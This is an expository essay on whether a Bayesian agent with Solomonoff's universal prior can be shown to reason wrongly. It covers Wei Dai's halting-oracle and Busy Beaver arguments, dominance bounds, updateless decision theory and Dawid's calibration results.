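# Can a Bayesian agent with a universal prior be shown to reason wrongly? The prior, the update and updateless decision theory

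## The claim and the concepts behind it

A Bayesian agent is an idealised reasoner that gives every possibility it considers a degree of belief, revises those degrees by one fixed rule when evidence arrives, and chooses the action it expects to turn out best. Philosophers, statisticians and economists use it as a model of perfect rationality. The rule does not determine the agent's first degrees of belief, which are called its prior. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed treating every computer program as a hypothesis about the world and believing the shorter programs more. This is called the universal prior. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) hold in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that it arguably solves the problem of formalising ideal inductive inference.

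Wei Dai is a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and decision theory. In *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), he wrote that an agent that combines the universal prior with Bayesian revision "would not be able to realize that the prior is wrong". He added that the agent also could not see that Bayesian revision is the wrong thing to do in some situations.

Dai wanted to know what lets people criticise their own standards of reasoning, and whether a machine could do the same. If nobody could build such a machine, he thought, the makers of a safe artificial intelligence would have to settle most of philosophy themselves, within decades. As evidence that people have this ability, he pointed to the history of probability. People began with no concept of it, developed wagers and expected value, then subjective probability and the universal prior, and later came to suspect that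 even these were wrong or incomplete. It is not obvious why natural selection would have given foragers the ability to do that. He contrasted people with the Bayesian agent, which might be highly intelligent and still never suspect that these ideas were wrong or incomplete. Dai (2023), in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, recalled that at about twenty he himself had thought subjective probability and the universal prior an elegant solution to the philosophy of science, until puzzles about copying and forgetting led him to decision theory.

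### Belief, choice and evidence

The agent's degrees of belief, or credences, are numbers assigned to a set of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, these numbers are probabilities if none is negative, they sum to one, and the credence in any proposition equals the sum of the credences in the possibilities where it is true.

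The best-known defence of these conditions is an argument about betting. Suppose that someone with credence 0.75 in a proposition will pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and likewise for other credences. If they also have credence 0.30 in its negation, their two credences add up to more than one, and they will buy a ticket on the proposition for $75 and a ticket on its negation for $30. They spend $105 and collect $100 whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Critics point out that a confident person may dislike betting, and that losing money seems a practical reason for a rule about belief. Still, one can show the bettor this mistake without telling them any new facts about the world.

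Utility is a number that measures how far an agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives. Briggs (2014), in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, defines the expected utility of an act as a weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, where each weight is the probability that the act will lead to that outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(a leads to o) × U(o), summed over all outcomes o.

An expected-utility maximiser picks the act with the highest expected utility, or equivalently the lowest expected loss. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a patient who has a 10 per cent chance of cancer after a medical test. Missing a real cancer is a loss of 1 unit, treating a healthy patient is a loss of 0.01, and a correct decision has no loss. The expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for treating the patient and 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for sending the patient home, so the agent treats the patient even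 though it thinks cancer is unlikely.

Evidence changes the agent's credences through conditioning, also known as Bayesian updating. On learning E, the agent sets to zero every possibility in which E is false, then multiplies all the others by a common factor so that they again sum to one. In symbols, for any hypothesis H,

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

When two possibilities both fit the evidence, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same, so if the agent thought one was twice as likely as the other, it still does. A possibility that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by anything gives zero. Dai's objection to the prior depends on this last property.

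Conditioning does not determine the agent's prior. After seeing a hundred black ravens, an agent will grow more confident under some priors that the next raven is black, and less confident under others, though both kinds of prior satisfy the three conditions above. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that is coherent in this sense, which makes it hard to say what a wrong prior would be. Objective Bayesians require more, usually that the agent spread credence evenly where there is no reason to do otherwise. Solomonoff's proposal is meant to provide an exception to the established view, which Sterkenburg (2026) describes in *Solomonoff Induction* as the view that every prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others, so that no prior is universal.

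### The universal prior

A program, for present purposes, is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a computer reads as instructions. The computers in question are Turing machines, mathematical models of a computer whose memory never runs out. Some of them are universal: given a suitable encoding, one such machine can run every program that any Turing machine can run. Fix a universal computer and call it U. Write everything the agent has observed so far as a string of bits, x. The universal prior gives x the weight

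M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output on U begins with x.

The program p is "minimal" if removing any bits from its end stops it from producing x. Without this condition, the sum would count the same program repeatedly, with different unused bits added to its end.

A program's weight is the chance that an endless random input to U, with each bit set by a fair coin toss, begins with that program. For a particular five-bit program, that chance is 1/32, or 2^(−5), and each extra bit halves it. M(x) is the chance that such an input makes U print something that begins with x. Chance processes in the world, such as coin tosses, need no separate treatment because a mixture of deterministic programs can reproduce their probabilities.

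Rathmanner and Hutter think this justifies Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simple explanations, since they begin with indifference among programs of equal length and end with a preference for short ones. Sterkenburg is not persuaded, because one can construct exactly the same family of priors from random inputs that are not fair coin tosses, and the link between probability and short descriptions then disappears. These priors provably predict well because they give some positive weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and it is unclear what simplicity adds.

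As a toy example, suppose U had only three programs, of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and the agent observed a single bit, a 1.

| Program | Length | Output | Weight | Credence before | Credence after a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0000… | 1/4 | 8/13 | 0 |
| B | 3 bits | 1010… | 1/8 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
| C | 5 bits | 1111… | 1/32 | 1/13 | 1/5 |

The three weights add up to 13/32, and dividing each by that total gives the credences before any evidence. The observed 1 contradicts A, so A's credence drops to zero. B is still four times as probable as C, and the two must now sum to one, so B gets 4/5 and C gets 1/5. Since B prints a 0 next and C prints a 1, the agent expects a 0 with probability 4/5. The formula gives the same answer, M(10)/M(1) = (1/8)/(5/32) = 4/5. If the agent cares only about money, and about each dollar equally, it will pay up to $8 for a ticket that pays $10 if the next bit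 is a 0.

Now suppose the next two bits are 1 and 0. No program in the table prints 110. After the second bit the agent was certain of C, so it gave a 0 in third place probability zero, and conditioning has no programs left to rescale. The full universal prior never fails this visibly, because for any finite string there is some program that prints it, if only by containing the whole string. A world can still be missing from the prior. The agent then keeps rescaling whichever programs have survived so far, and nothing in the update shows that the world is missing.

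When a program does generate the world, an agent with the universal prior eventually predicts almost perfectly. Suppose that the shortest program for the agent's observations is 100 bits long. At each step, the probability the agent gives to the true next bit falls short of one by some amount. Rathmanner and Hutter set out a bound under which these shortfalls add up to at most 100 × ln 2, or about 69, over an infinite future. The total can stay that small only if the shortfalls shrink towards zero. The agent needs only a positive starting weight on the truth, though a smaller weight makes the bound larger.

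The guarantee is limited in practice because no program can compute M exactly. A computer can only approximate its value from below, with no way to determine how close the approximation is, so the agent Dai criticises is an idealisation that nobody could build.

The choice of U matters too. For any string, however complicated, some universal computer prints it from a one-bit program. Rathmanner and Hutter regard this as a nuisance confined to contrived machines, though they concede that "natural" machines have no rigorous definition. Sterkenburg gives it more weight, noting that a change of machine can alter the probability of any given sequence by any ratio. The universal prior is therefore a family of priors, one for each machine, and their predictions can differ for a long time.

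### What being shown wrong could mean

One reader of *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* asked what it could mean to realise that a prior is wrong, given that the prior determines how the agent's beliefs will change. "Shown to reason wrongly" can mean at least three things, and the following sections test each of Dai's charges in all three senses.

An outsider may see that the agent's probabilities exclude the truth. Rathmanner and Hutter require only that the true hypothesis be among those a Bayesian considers. The standard example of a violation is a world that contains a halting oracle, a device that correctly determines whether any given program will ever stop, which no program can do. To call the agent wrong in this sense, someone must know or suppose something the agent cannot. The agent's predictions may be no worse for the error, since programs that do have positive weight might predict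 its observations just as well.

An agent may also do worse by its own earlier standard. Before it sees any evidence, it can calculate the expected utility of every complete plan, meaning a list of what to do after each possible observation. If it later departs from the plan it ranked highest, one can compute the loss from its own probabilities and utilities, as with the two betting tickets. Dai's objection to updating is that it leads to this kind of loss. In the discussion under his post, defenders of the objection cited counterfactual mugging, a problem in which a predictor asks the agent for money after a coin lands one way. Had the coin landed the other way, the predictor would have paid the agent, provided the agent is one that pays when asked. Dai's alternative, updateless decision theory, chooses what is best by the prior without conditioning on the observation.

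Another reader doubted that losses prove anything, because an agent that loses money on a bet may not have money as its goal. That objection has some force when an outsider picks the bet and the currency, but none when the loss is measured in the agent's own utilities. A defender of conditioning can better reply that the agent now knows more than it did when it ranked the plans, and need not defer to its earlier, less informed self.

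By using the word "realize", Dai also requires an argument that the agent itself would accept. A Bayesian maximiser treats an argument as one more observation, which can change what it does only by changing its expected utilities. Dai held that such an agent would not try to answer questions about how one ought to reason, or "be persuaded by any answers we might come up with". His intuition was that this would reveal a defect in the agent rather than make the error a matter of opinion, but he asked how anyone could tell.

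A commenter called a blind spot that its owner can never notice "self-shadowing", and observed that humans might have such blind spots too. Dai agreed that nobody could be sure, but he thought there was a reasonable chance that people have none, because a single ability to philosophise, given enough raw intelligence, might overcome them all. A rival conjecture in the same exchange was that people just have so many unrelated rules of thumb that these seldom all fail together.

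He had been less definite about the agent a year earlier. In *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Dai (2009) started from the idea that a Bayesian "isn't supposed to change his prior", then wondered whether the agent might build an external device that could compute what programs cannot. The agent and the device together might then behave like an agent with a different prior.

Each charge therefore claims both that the agent has a fault and that the agent can't see it, and one claim can be true without the other. A prior might exclude the truth even though the agent's own calculations give it reason to rely on a device that does better. The second claim is easier to challenge in the charge against updating. If conditioning makes the agent do worse by its own earlier standard, the agent can calculate this at that earlier time, which gives it an argument against conditioning in the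 only terms it accepts.

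## Worlds that a universal prior rules out

Dai had argued against the prior five years before *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, in *is induction unformalizable?* (Dai, 2005). Dai imagined an advanced alien civilisation that contacts Earth and announces that some of the laws of physics are uncomputable, meaning that no program could work out their consequences. The aliens claim to make black boxes that act as halting oracles and answer one question an hour. They give away one box as a sample and offer more at a reasonable price, on condition that nobody looks inside. Scientists test the sample in every way they can think of and find no fault, and many people are ready to buy. But the artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud has a universal prior. It forbids the sale, declaring that halting oracles have zero probability of existing and that the sample must therefore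 have answered correctly by chance.

Dai concluded that the universal prior does not fully capture the intuitive notion of induction, because people would stop disbelieving in uncomputable phenomena if they saw enough evidence.

### Why the probability is zero

If all programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the oracle's answers form an endless string, with a 1 for each program that halts and a 0 for each that runs forever. No program can print this string. If one did, somebody could write a program D that looks up its own entry in the string and does the opposite, running forever if the entry is 1 and halting if it is 0. D's entry would then be wrong whether it was 1 or 0.

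The universal prior gives an infinite string positive probability only if some program prints it. No program prints the oracle's complete string, so its probability is zero. Every finite beginning of the string has positive probability, but conditioning on a longer beginning cannot raise the complete string's probability above zero.

The zero probability applies to a statement about infinitely many answers. An agent can reject that statement and still fully expect the next answer to be correct, so the verdict of pure chance does not follow.

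### Stronger computers and set theory

Basing the prior on a stronger computer, such as an ordinary one with a halting oracle attached, does not solve the problem. Programs for that computer can easily print the oracle's string, but the argument about D still applies because none of them can work out which programs for the stronger computer halt. The new prior therefore gives zero probability to a device that can. Dai saw that the same problem recurs one level up, whichever computer one chooses.

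Sterkenburg gives a related argument about predictors that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor assigns no more probability than the other, and making that the next bit. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. So a predictor that learns every computable sequence cannot be computable. The same argument applies if the predictor and the rule that builds the sequence both have access to a halting oracle, and again at each further level.

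Dai had earlier proposed skipping all these levels by measuring simplicity in the language of set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics. If the language has n symbols, a description l symbols long adds n^(−l) to the weight of whatever it describes. Set theory can define the halting oracle's string even though no program can print it, so the oracle gets a positive probability. The measure still gives zero probability to a device that decides whether any given statement of set theory is true, although Dai thought such a device was very unlikely but not impossible. The device has no finite description in set theory because, by a theorem of the logician Alfred Tarski, no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own statements. If it could, one could use the definition to build a statement that amounts to "this statement is not true", which would be true exactly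 if it were not.

A reader of Dai's later list of puzzles, *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, asked how such a prior would treat the description "0 if the continuum hypothesis is true, otherwise 1". The continuum hypothesis is a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Dai suggested that the description should count towards whichever number is correct. An agent with this prior would then often be unable to know its own probabilities. Dai hoped that a general theory of mathematical uncertainty might deal with this, and noted that the original universal prior, which is also uncomputable, seems to need such a theory too.

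Dai also found an argument that covers every candidate at once. It is modelled on Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest integer that no phrase of fewer than thirteen words defines", a phrase that itself has only twelve words. Let P be any prior over the integers, and let x be the smallest integer to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. This definition of x is quite short, so a prior that favours integers with short descriptions ought to give x a far higher probability. Since P gives x a probability below 1/3^^^3, P is not universal.

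Abram Demski asked whether Dai's argument depends on treating length as the only thing that matters. Dai replied with a version that assumes only that a universal prior should dominate its rivals, meaning that it gives everything at least some fixed fraction of the probability a rival gives it. Given a proposed universal prior P, Dai constructs a new prior that, for each n, gives probability 1/3^n to the smallest integer to which P gives less than 1/3^^^n. At n = 2 the new prior gives 1/9 where P gives less than one in 7.6 trillion, and the ratio then grows without limit, so P does not dominate the new prior. Defining the new prior takes a language at most one level above the one that defines P.

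One reader objected that the phrase describing x doesn't count as a description by Solomonoff's standard, because a computer cannot use it to find x. Dai answered that a correct account of induction should also count short descriptions that no computer can use, since uncomputable physics might allow somebody to build a device that finds and outputs x. This answer makes the Berry argument more general than the story of the aliens but hardly independent of it, since anyone who thinks that only computable descriptions matter will resist both.

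### What the gap costs in prediction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on artificial intelligence, replied to Dai that the universal prior "isn't trying to assume the universe is computable". He said its purpose is to do at least as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities to the universe. If a person's reasoning about uncomputable things is itself a computation, that reasoning is already among the programs in the prior.

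Log loss makes this exact. If a predictor gave probability p to the bit that appears, its loss is −log₂ p bits, which is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and three bits if p was 1/8. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, their losses add, and the total loss on a string x is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the whole of x.

Now let q be any computable predictor. Some program, k bits long, makes the universal computer U turn further coin tosses into strings that appear with exactly the probabilities q gives them. Recall that M(x), the weight the universal prior gives x, is the chance that a random input makes U print something beginning with x. With chance 2^(−k) the random input begins with the program for q, and x then appears with chance q(x). Other inputs may also print x, so

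M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) × q(x).

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of M on x ≤ loss of q on x + k.

So the universal prior's total loss never exceeds q's by more than k bits, however long the string is. If the program for q is 10,000 bits long, the difference is at most 10,000 bits, whether after a million observations or a trillion.

Unlike the guarantee in the previous section, this dominance bound does not require the world itself to be computable, because its derivation does not depend on where x came from. Sterkenburg describes this as moving from restricting what nature can do to restricting what forecasters can do, and the second restriction is much easier to defend. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish, who remarked that nature, as far as he knows, does not have the computational limits that statisticians have.

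A comment under *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity* applies the bound to the aliens' box. If believing the aliens means assigning particular probabilities to future observations, then a human whose thinking is computable cannot outperform the universal prior by more than a constant. The constant may be enormous, because k is the length of a program that reproduces the human's forecasts, but it does not grow. Dai conceded this point and wrote that a person might come to believe in uncomputable physics without gaining any advantage in a prediction game.

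The imitation can extend to using the box. A program in the mixture might not try to predict the box's answers but still treat each answer, once given, as correct when predicting other things. If people who trust the box make better forecasts elsewhere, programs that reason the same way will gain weight.

The agent can match those people's predictions without coming to believe what they believe, just as a bookmaker can copy an astrologer's odds without believing in astrology. The mixture can contain a program that computes what a believer in the halting oracle would say. As that program predicts well, its weight rises and the agent's forecasts move towards the believer's, but the proposition that the box is right about every program still has probability zero. The imitation reply therefore does not provide the prior Demski wanted, which would allow explicit recognition of a halting oracle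 given enough evidence. How much this matters depends on what the agent needs the proposition for.

### The halting answers worked through

The agent need not do badly at predicting the box, even though no program can print all of the box's answers. Suppose someone asks the box about a fixed list of five programs, three of which halt. Anyone who knows that exactly three halt can run all five in parallel, one step each in turn, until three have stopped, and then declare that the other two never will. For any list of n programs, the number that halt determines every answer, and since this number lies between 0 and n, it takes only about log₂ n bits to write down.

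For each n there is therefore a short program that prints all n answers, consisting of a fixed routine and the right count. Programs with too low a count stop waiting too early and print that some halting program runs forever, so conditioning eliminates them when the box's answer differs. Programs with too high a count wait forever and print nothing. By the dominance bound, the universal prior's total loss on the n answers is no more than the length of the program with the right count. For a million programs, the count takes 20 bits, and marking where the list ends may take about as many again. The total loss is then at most tens of bits plus a constant for the routine, compared with a million bits for someone who predicted every answer with a coin toss.

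The figure agrees with a result that the mathematician Jānis Barzdins proved in 1968 and that *Time-Bounded Incompressibility of Compressible Strings and Sequences* (Daylight, Koolen and Vitányi, 2008) restates. It concerns sets whose members a program can list one by one, in any order, such as the set of programs that halt. For any such set, a description of the first n yes-or-no answers about membership needs at most log n + c bits if the reader already knows n. The paper also reports a later result by Martin Kummer that some sets need at least 2 log n − c bits for infinitely many n if the reader does not know n. For a million answers, 2 log n is about 40 bits.

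The universal prior's loss keeps growing, because a longer list needs a new count. A forecaster with an oracle would lose nothing. But doubling the list adds only a bit or two to the loss, so on almost every question, an agent that gives the oracle zero probability predicts the oracle's answer nearly as well as if it had it.

It can do so only because the ideal prior is uncomputable. M includes the program with the right count, however long that program takes to finish, and no computer can find the count in general. The second half of Barzdins's result, as Daylight and colleagues state it, is that there is a listable set for which, under any computable limit on running time, describing the first n answers takes at least a fixed fraction of n bits. A computable predictor with a small loss would give a short description that could be decoded within such a limit, so every computable predictor's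 loss on this set grows in proportion to n. A real machine that approximates the universal prior would therefore do no better on this set than a computable human. Sterkenburg observes that any computable approximation also lacks the guarantee of learning every computable sequence.

The saving comes from redundancy in the halting answers, and some uncomputable sequences have no redundancy. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, defined the number Ω as the probability that a program halts when coin tosses supply its bits and the program itself determines where it ends. The first 20 binary digits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to 20 bits halt, and there may be about a million such programs. The digits contain the same information as the answers, without the repetition. If the aliens' box printed the digits of Ω, even the ideal prior would lose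 about one bit per digit, as it would when predicting coin tosses. No computable human would do better by more than a constant number of bits. But if two boxes both printed Ω, the prior would soon learn to predict the second from the first.

### Boxes that only look like oracles

Dai's story assumes that the scientists' tests are good evidence of a halting oracle. Hal Finney (2005), a computer scientist replying on the same mailing list, asked how good the evidence could be. If the scientists set a problem they have already solved, success might only mean that the box has more computing power than humanity. If they set one they cannot solve, they must still be able to check the answer. But perhaps every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, a possibility that computer scientists call P = NP and that no one has proved or refuted. The aliens might have found a fast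 method for all such problems and put it in the box. Finney thought this much easier to accept than a true oracle, and added that a box which solved everything people gave it would probably be worth the money even if it was not an oracle.

Dai answered a week later that one could use the box to search for a proof that settles P = NP. One could also test it on hard problems built around a solution chosen in advance, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. These tests would show whether the box had only modest computing power, but they would not distinguish an oracle from a sufficiently powerful ordinary computer.

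Logicians had discussed the same difficulty a year earlier on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. One post, *Crystal Ball Theory/more*, considers questions with a limit, such as whether a program halts within 10^100 steps. Methods exist for catching an impostor on such questions with high probability and very little computation. The post expresses doubt that anything similar could exist for the claim that a program will never halt, because no finite certificate seems able to establish it. Tim Chow imagined a rival group of aliens who warn that the first group are charlatans. The rivals say the charlatans have monitored human mathematics, worked out which answers people can verify, and stored those answers in the box. The rivals offer an ordinary computer 10^100 times as powerful as any on Earth.

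Taranovsky's *On Hypercomputation* describes an intermediate device, the "weak hypercomputer", proposed by the logician Harvey Friedman. It answers the halting question correctly for all programs up to a certain length. It is compatible with computable physics, since a finite table of answers would be enough, and it may have almost all the practical benefits of an oracle. Taranovsky thinks people could verify a weak hypercomputer. To verify a true oracle, they would have to establish that it still works on inputs larger than the number of atoms in the universe.

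Because of these devices, the artificial intelligence in Dai's story has no reason to attribute the box's correct answers to chance. One hypothesis is that the box reports whether a program halts within 3^^^3 steps. A short program can compute this, though it would take absurdly long to run, and its answers match the oracle's in every case anyone could check by watching a program stop. Suppose this hypothesis adds 300 bits to the description of the world, and the box has correctly answered 1,000 questions that would each have been a coin toss for a guesser. The prior favours chance by a factor of 2^300, but the answers favour the bounded device by a factor of 2^1000. The agent therefore ends up overwhelmingly confident that the box does something very like what the aliens claim, and could reasonably buy one.

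A person who starts with a small positive probability for a true oracle is not much better off. The true oracle and the device with the 3^^^3 limit both predict every answer the scientists can verify, so conditioning doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. Evidence can rule out bounded devices whose limits are too low, which raises the person's confidence in the oracle. But the person's initial probability also came from a prior, and the tests don't show that it was the right size.

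### Bets on Busy Beaver numbers

So far, an agent with a universal prior has lost very little. Dai then looked for a game in which such an agent does worse than a computable human by an unlimited amount. His first attempt in the 2009 discussion used an adversary with uncomputable powers that works out which bit the agent thinks more likely and always produces the other one. The agent guesses wrong every time. Someone who always guesses 0 is right whenever the agent guesses 1, which happens infinitely often.

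Yudkowsky objected that counting wrong guesses is the wrong test. An adversary can force wrong guesses from any fixed method of deciding. He expected the agent's probabilities to approach 50 per cent, so that its total log loss would be only a finite amount greater than that of someone who treated the sequence as fair coin flips. He asked whether there was a natural case of the problem, with no superior intelligence working against the agent.

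Dai's answer used the Busy Beaver function. Aaronson defines BB(n) as the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n internal states can take before halting, if it starts on a blank tape. BB(n) grows faster than any function a program can compute, since anyone who could compute it would know how long to wait before concluding that a machine will never halt.

The game uses an endless string made of BB(1) ones and a zero, then BB(2) ones and a zero, then BB(4) ones and a zero, with the argument doubling each time. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is a zero and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever the bit is. A person who knows how the string is built can reason that, after the first few stretches of ones, the next zero is too far away to guess, and that betting on 1 throughout a stretch earns vastly more than the single unit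 for catching the zero. The person therefore always bets on 1, and can prove that this is better than any other computable strategy.

An agent with the universal prior bets on 0 whenever it assigns a zero a probability above 2^(−100). This happens in rounds whose numbers have a short description given the string so far, such as twice the previous Busy Beaver number, or its square times three plus four. Once the numbers are large, the next zero never comes in such a round, because describing the next Busy Beaver number takes more than 100 additional bits. So all these bets fail, and each time the agent misses the 2^(−100) it could have had. This happens again in every later stretch between zeros, so the total shortfall grows without limit.

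Comparing the agent with the person is fair even though nobody told the agent how the string is built, because the case for the universal prior was that it keeps up with every computable rival to within a constant, including well-informed ones. The dominance bound still holds here, so the agent's log loss stays within a constant of any computable predictor's. But the bound does not protect the agent's winnings, because a slight error in a probability can change which bet looks better, and this can happen infinitely often.

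The agent loses little, though. Fewer than 2^100 rounds in a stretch can have descriptions shorter than 100 bits, so the agent loses less than one unit per stretch, and the stretches soon become longer than anything computable. Dai anticipated this and suggested a slower sequence in which each new number is the smallest that takes more than 100 bits to describe given the earlier ones. Successive numbers are then at most about 2^101 apart, so the losses keep recurring at intervals of that scale, but the agent still loses no more than 2^(−100) in any single round.

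Dai explained that the person wins because a computable reasoner need not have computable probabilities. Someone might think that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and be offered BB(101) for guessing 0 correctly. They can see that the bet is worth taking although they cannot compute either number. More generally, one can sometimes prove that act A has a higher expected utility than act B without being able to calculate either. The dominance bound applies to rivals that compute their forecasts, so it does not cover a person who reasons this way. Demski preferred to say that the person's probabilities are incompletely specified, because logic can prove only some facts about them. Dai agreed that for some choices nothing could be proved either way, and he had no theory of what to do then.

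### Whether the intuition is at fault

Dai ended his 2005 message undecided whether induction is impossible to formalise, nobody has yet found the right way to do it, or the human intuition is wrong. Ben Goertzel, another artificial intelligence researcher, took the second view in a reply that Marchal (2005) reproduces. He held that the flaw was in using algorithmic information theory to formalise induction, and that other formalisations were still possible.

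Several readers of *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* thought the intuition was at fault. One suggested that if such a device ever turned up, people should redefine "computable" to include whatever it outputs. Scientists could sensibly do that, but the agent's procedure has no step for it, which was Dai's complaint. Another reader thought that a device for deciding truth might be inconceivable rather than improbable, because one could ask it about a sentence that describes its own answer. Dai replied that the device judges statements of a particular logic, and that describing the universe containing it would require a stronger logic. This seems right, and an ordinary halting oracle does not raise the problem, since mathematicians define it without contradiction.

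The intuition that people would come to believe in the oracle looks weaker after the discussion of tests, because their evidence would fit a bounded device equally well. Still, a true oracle is a coherent possibility, nobody has shown that physics excludes it, and nobody has defended giving it a probability of exactly zero. Dai asks whether the universal prior might nevertheless be "good enough", so that a machine approximating it would do as well as any other machine people might build, despite having beliefs that people would consider incorrect.

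For an agent that cares only about its future observations, the answer is close to yes, with exceptions such as the Busy Beaver bets. Many people also care about things they will never observe. Suppose the aliens report that a large population lives in a region from which no signal can ever reach Earth, that their minds depend on uncomputable physics, and that a dollar would save them from a disaster. No future observation depends on whether this is true, so being wrong about it cannot make a forecast wrong. A person who gives the story one chance in a billion might still pay, if the population is large enough. Programs that imitate such a person do not help the agent here, because they contribute only forecasts to the mixture. An agent with the universal prior gives the story probability zero, so it keeps the dollar even if its utility depends on those people's lives.

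## Whether the agent can discover that its prior is wrong

An agent whose prior excludes the truth might still recover if it could compare that prior with others and switch to a better one. An expected-utility maximiser can make this comparison, but only by using probabilities from the prior it is examining.

### How the agent scores a rival prior

Suppose a machine is about to print an endless string of bits. An agent's prior, P, gives probability 0.8 to all 1s and 0.2 to all 0s. Someone offers to replace P with a prior Q that also gives some probability to alternating bits. The agent wants to minimize its log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability its prior gives to the string that appears.

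| String | Probability under P | Loss with P | Probability under Q | Loss with Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1111… | 0.8 | 0.322 | 0.7 | 0.515 |
| 0000… | 0.2 | 2.322 | 0.2 | 2.322 |
| 1010… | 0 | infinite | 0.1 | 3.322 |

To decide, the agent weights these losses by P. Its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.722 bits if it keeps P and 0.8 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.876 bits if it changes to Q. The infinite loss does not enter the calculation, because the agent gives alternating bits probability zero. In the agent's view, changing to Q adds 0.154 bits of expected loss and protects only against something that will not happen, so it keeps P. An outsider who thinks the bits might alternate would accept that small increase to avoid the infinite loss.

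It will decline every other prior too. The extra loss it expects from changing to Q is

Σ P(h) × log₂(P(h)/Q(h)), summed over the possibilities h to which P gives positive probability.

This sum is never negative. For any positive t, ln t ≤ t − 1. Substituting t = Q(h)/P(h), multiplying by P(h) and summing over h gives Σ P(h) × ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ≤ Σ Q(h) − Σ P(h). The right-hand side is at most zero because P sums to one and Q sums to at most one. Reversing the sign gives the result.

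The same holds for utilities of any kind. A different prior helps the agent only by leading it to act differently, and every act it would choose under Q was already available. It passed over those acts because others had at least as high an expected utility under P. The exceptions are cases where something in the world responds to the prior itself, for example if somebody pays the agent to hold Q. The agent may also defer to an expert who has seen more, but then it treats the expert's opinion as evidence, and P determines how much that evidence counts.

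A prior is the earliest standard an agent has, so there is no earlier standard by which it could fail. A long record of bad forecasts might still convince the agent that its prior is wrong.

### Certainty of being well calibrated

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days he gave a 30 per cent chance of rain, and likewise for other percentages. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), the statistician Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian who learns each day's outcome before making the next forecast is certain that he will be well calibrated in the long run.

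In Dawid's theorem, someone chooses days on which to test the forecaster. They may use any rule, as long as whether a day is included depends only on what the forecaster knew the day before. They then compare the proportion of those days on which it rained with the average probability he gave to rain. The forecaster's own prior assigns probability one to the difference shrinking to zero as the number of test days grows.

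To see why, we can define each day's error as the outcome (1 if it rains, 0 if it does not) minus the forecast. Whatever has happened so far, the forecaster's expected error for tomorrow is zero, because his forecast is his probability of rain. His errors therefore accumulate like winnings in a fair game, and their average tends to zero.

Suppose that each day he also names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is as likely to exceed as to fall below. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded his figure 80 times. By his prior, the chance of at least 80 such days was less than one in a billion. He took the earlier results into account when he chose each figure, and he takes all 100 into account when he chooses the next. So he must regard the record as a coincidence, even though it suggests that he guesses too low, and put the chance that the maximum exceeds his next figure at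 one half. Dawid concluded that such a forecaster has to completely discount the possibility that he is miscalibrated, however strong the evidence.

A Bayesian forecaster can still learn from his mistakes in the ways his prior allows. If it includes the hypothesis that the climate is warming, a run of hot days will raise his probabilities for hot weather. But if he then raises them again because probabilities like his tend to be too low, he gives two probabilities to the same event. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, found that the result depends on feedback. Someone who assigns probabilities to many events without learning any of the outcomes can coherently doubt their own calibration, unless they regard the events as independent.

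Dawid gives an example of a forecaster whose prior is too narrow. The forecaster assumes that each bit in a string is an independent toss of one coin of unknown bias, and considers every bias equally likely. After r 1s in n bits, he gives the next 1 a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2). If the string is in fact 101010…, his forecasts approach one half, and half the bits are 1s, so he looks well calibrated. But he fails a test on only the bits that follow a 1, because they are all 0s and he keeps giving each a probability near one half of being a 1. He will never find the pattern, because every hypothesis he considers makes the order of the bits irrelevant. An agent with a universal prior would find it quickly, since a short program prints alternating bits.

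However, every prior gives miscalibrated forecasts on some sequence of outcomes. Suppose that, as with the adversary in the previous section, it rains exactly on the days when the forecaster gives rain a probability below one half. His forecasts are then too low by more than half on those days and too high by at least half on all the others, and at least one of these groups of days is infinite. Dawid had left open whether a forecaster with some coherent prior might always avoid miscalibration by monitoring his own record, and Oakes (1985) proved that no such prior exists.

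Dawid found these consequences hard to accept. He was attracted to what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, that one should not give probability zero to anything that might happen. A coherent forecaster breaks this rule by giving probability zero to miscalibration, which might happen. Dawid thought people should treat their priors like a computer program for medical diagnosis, using them while they work and altering or discarding them when their predictions clash with reality. He conceded that this approach is "intrinsically incoherent" and that nothing guarantees it will work better than coherence.

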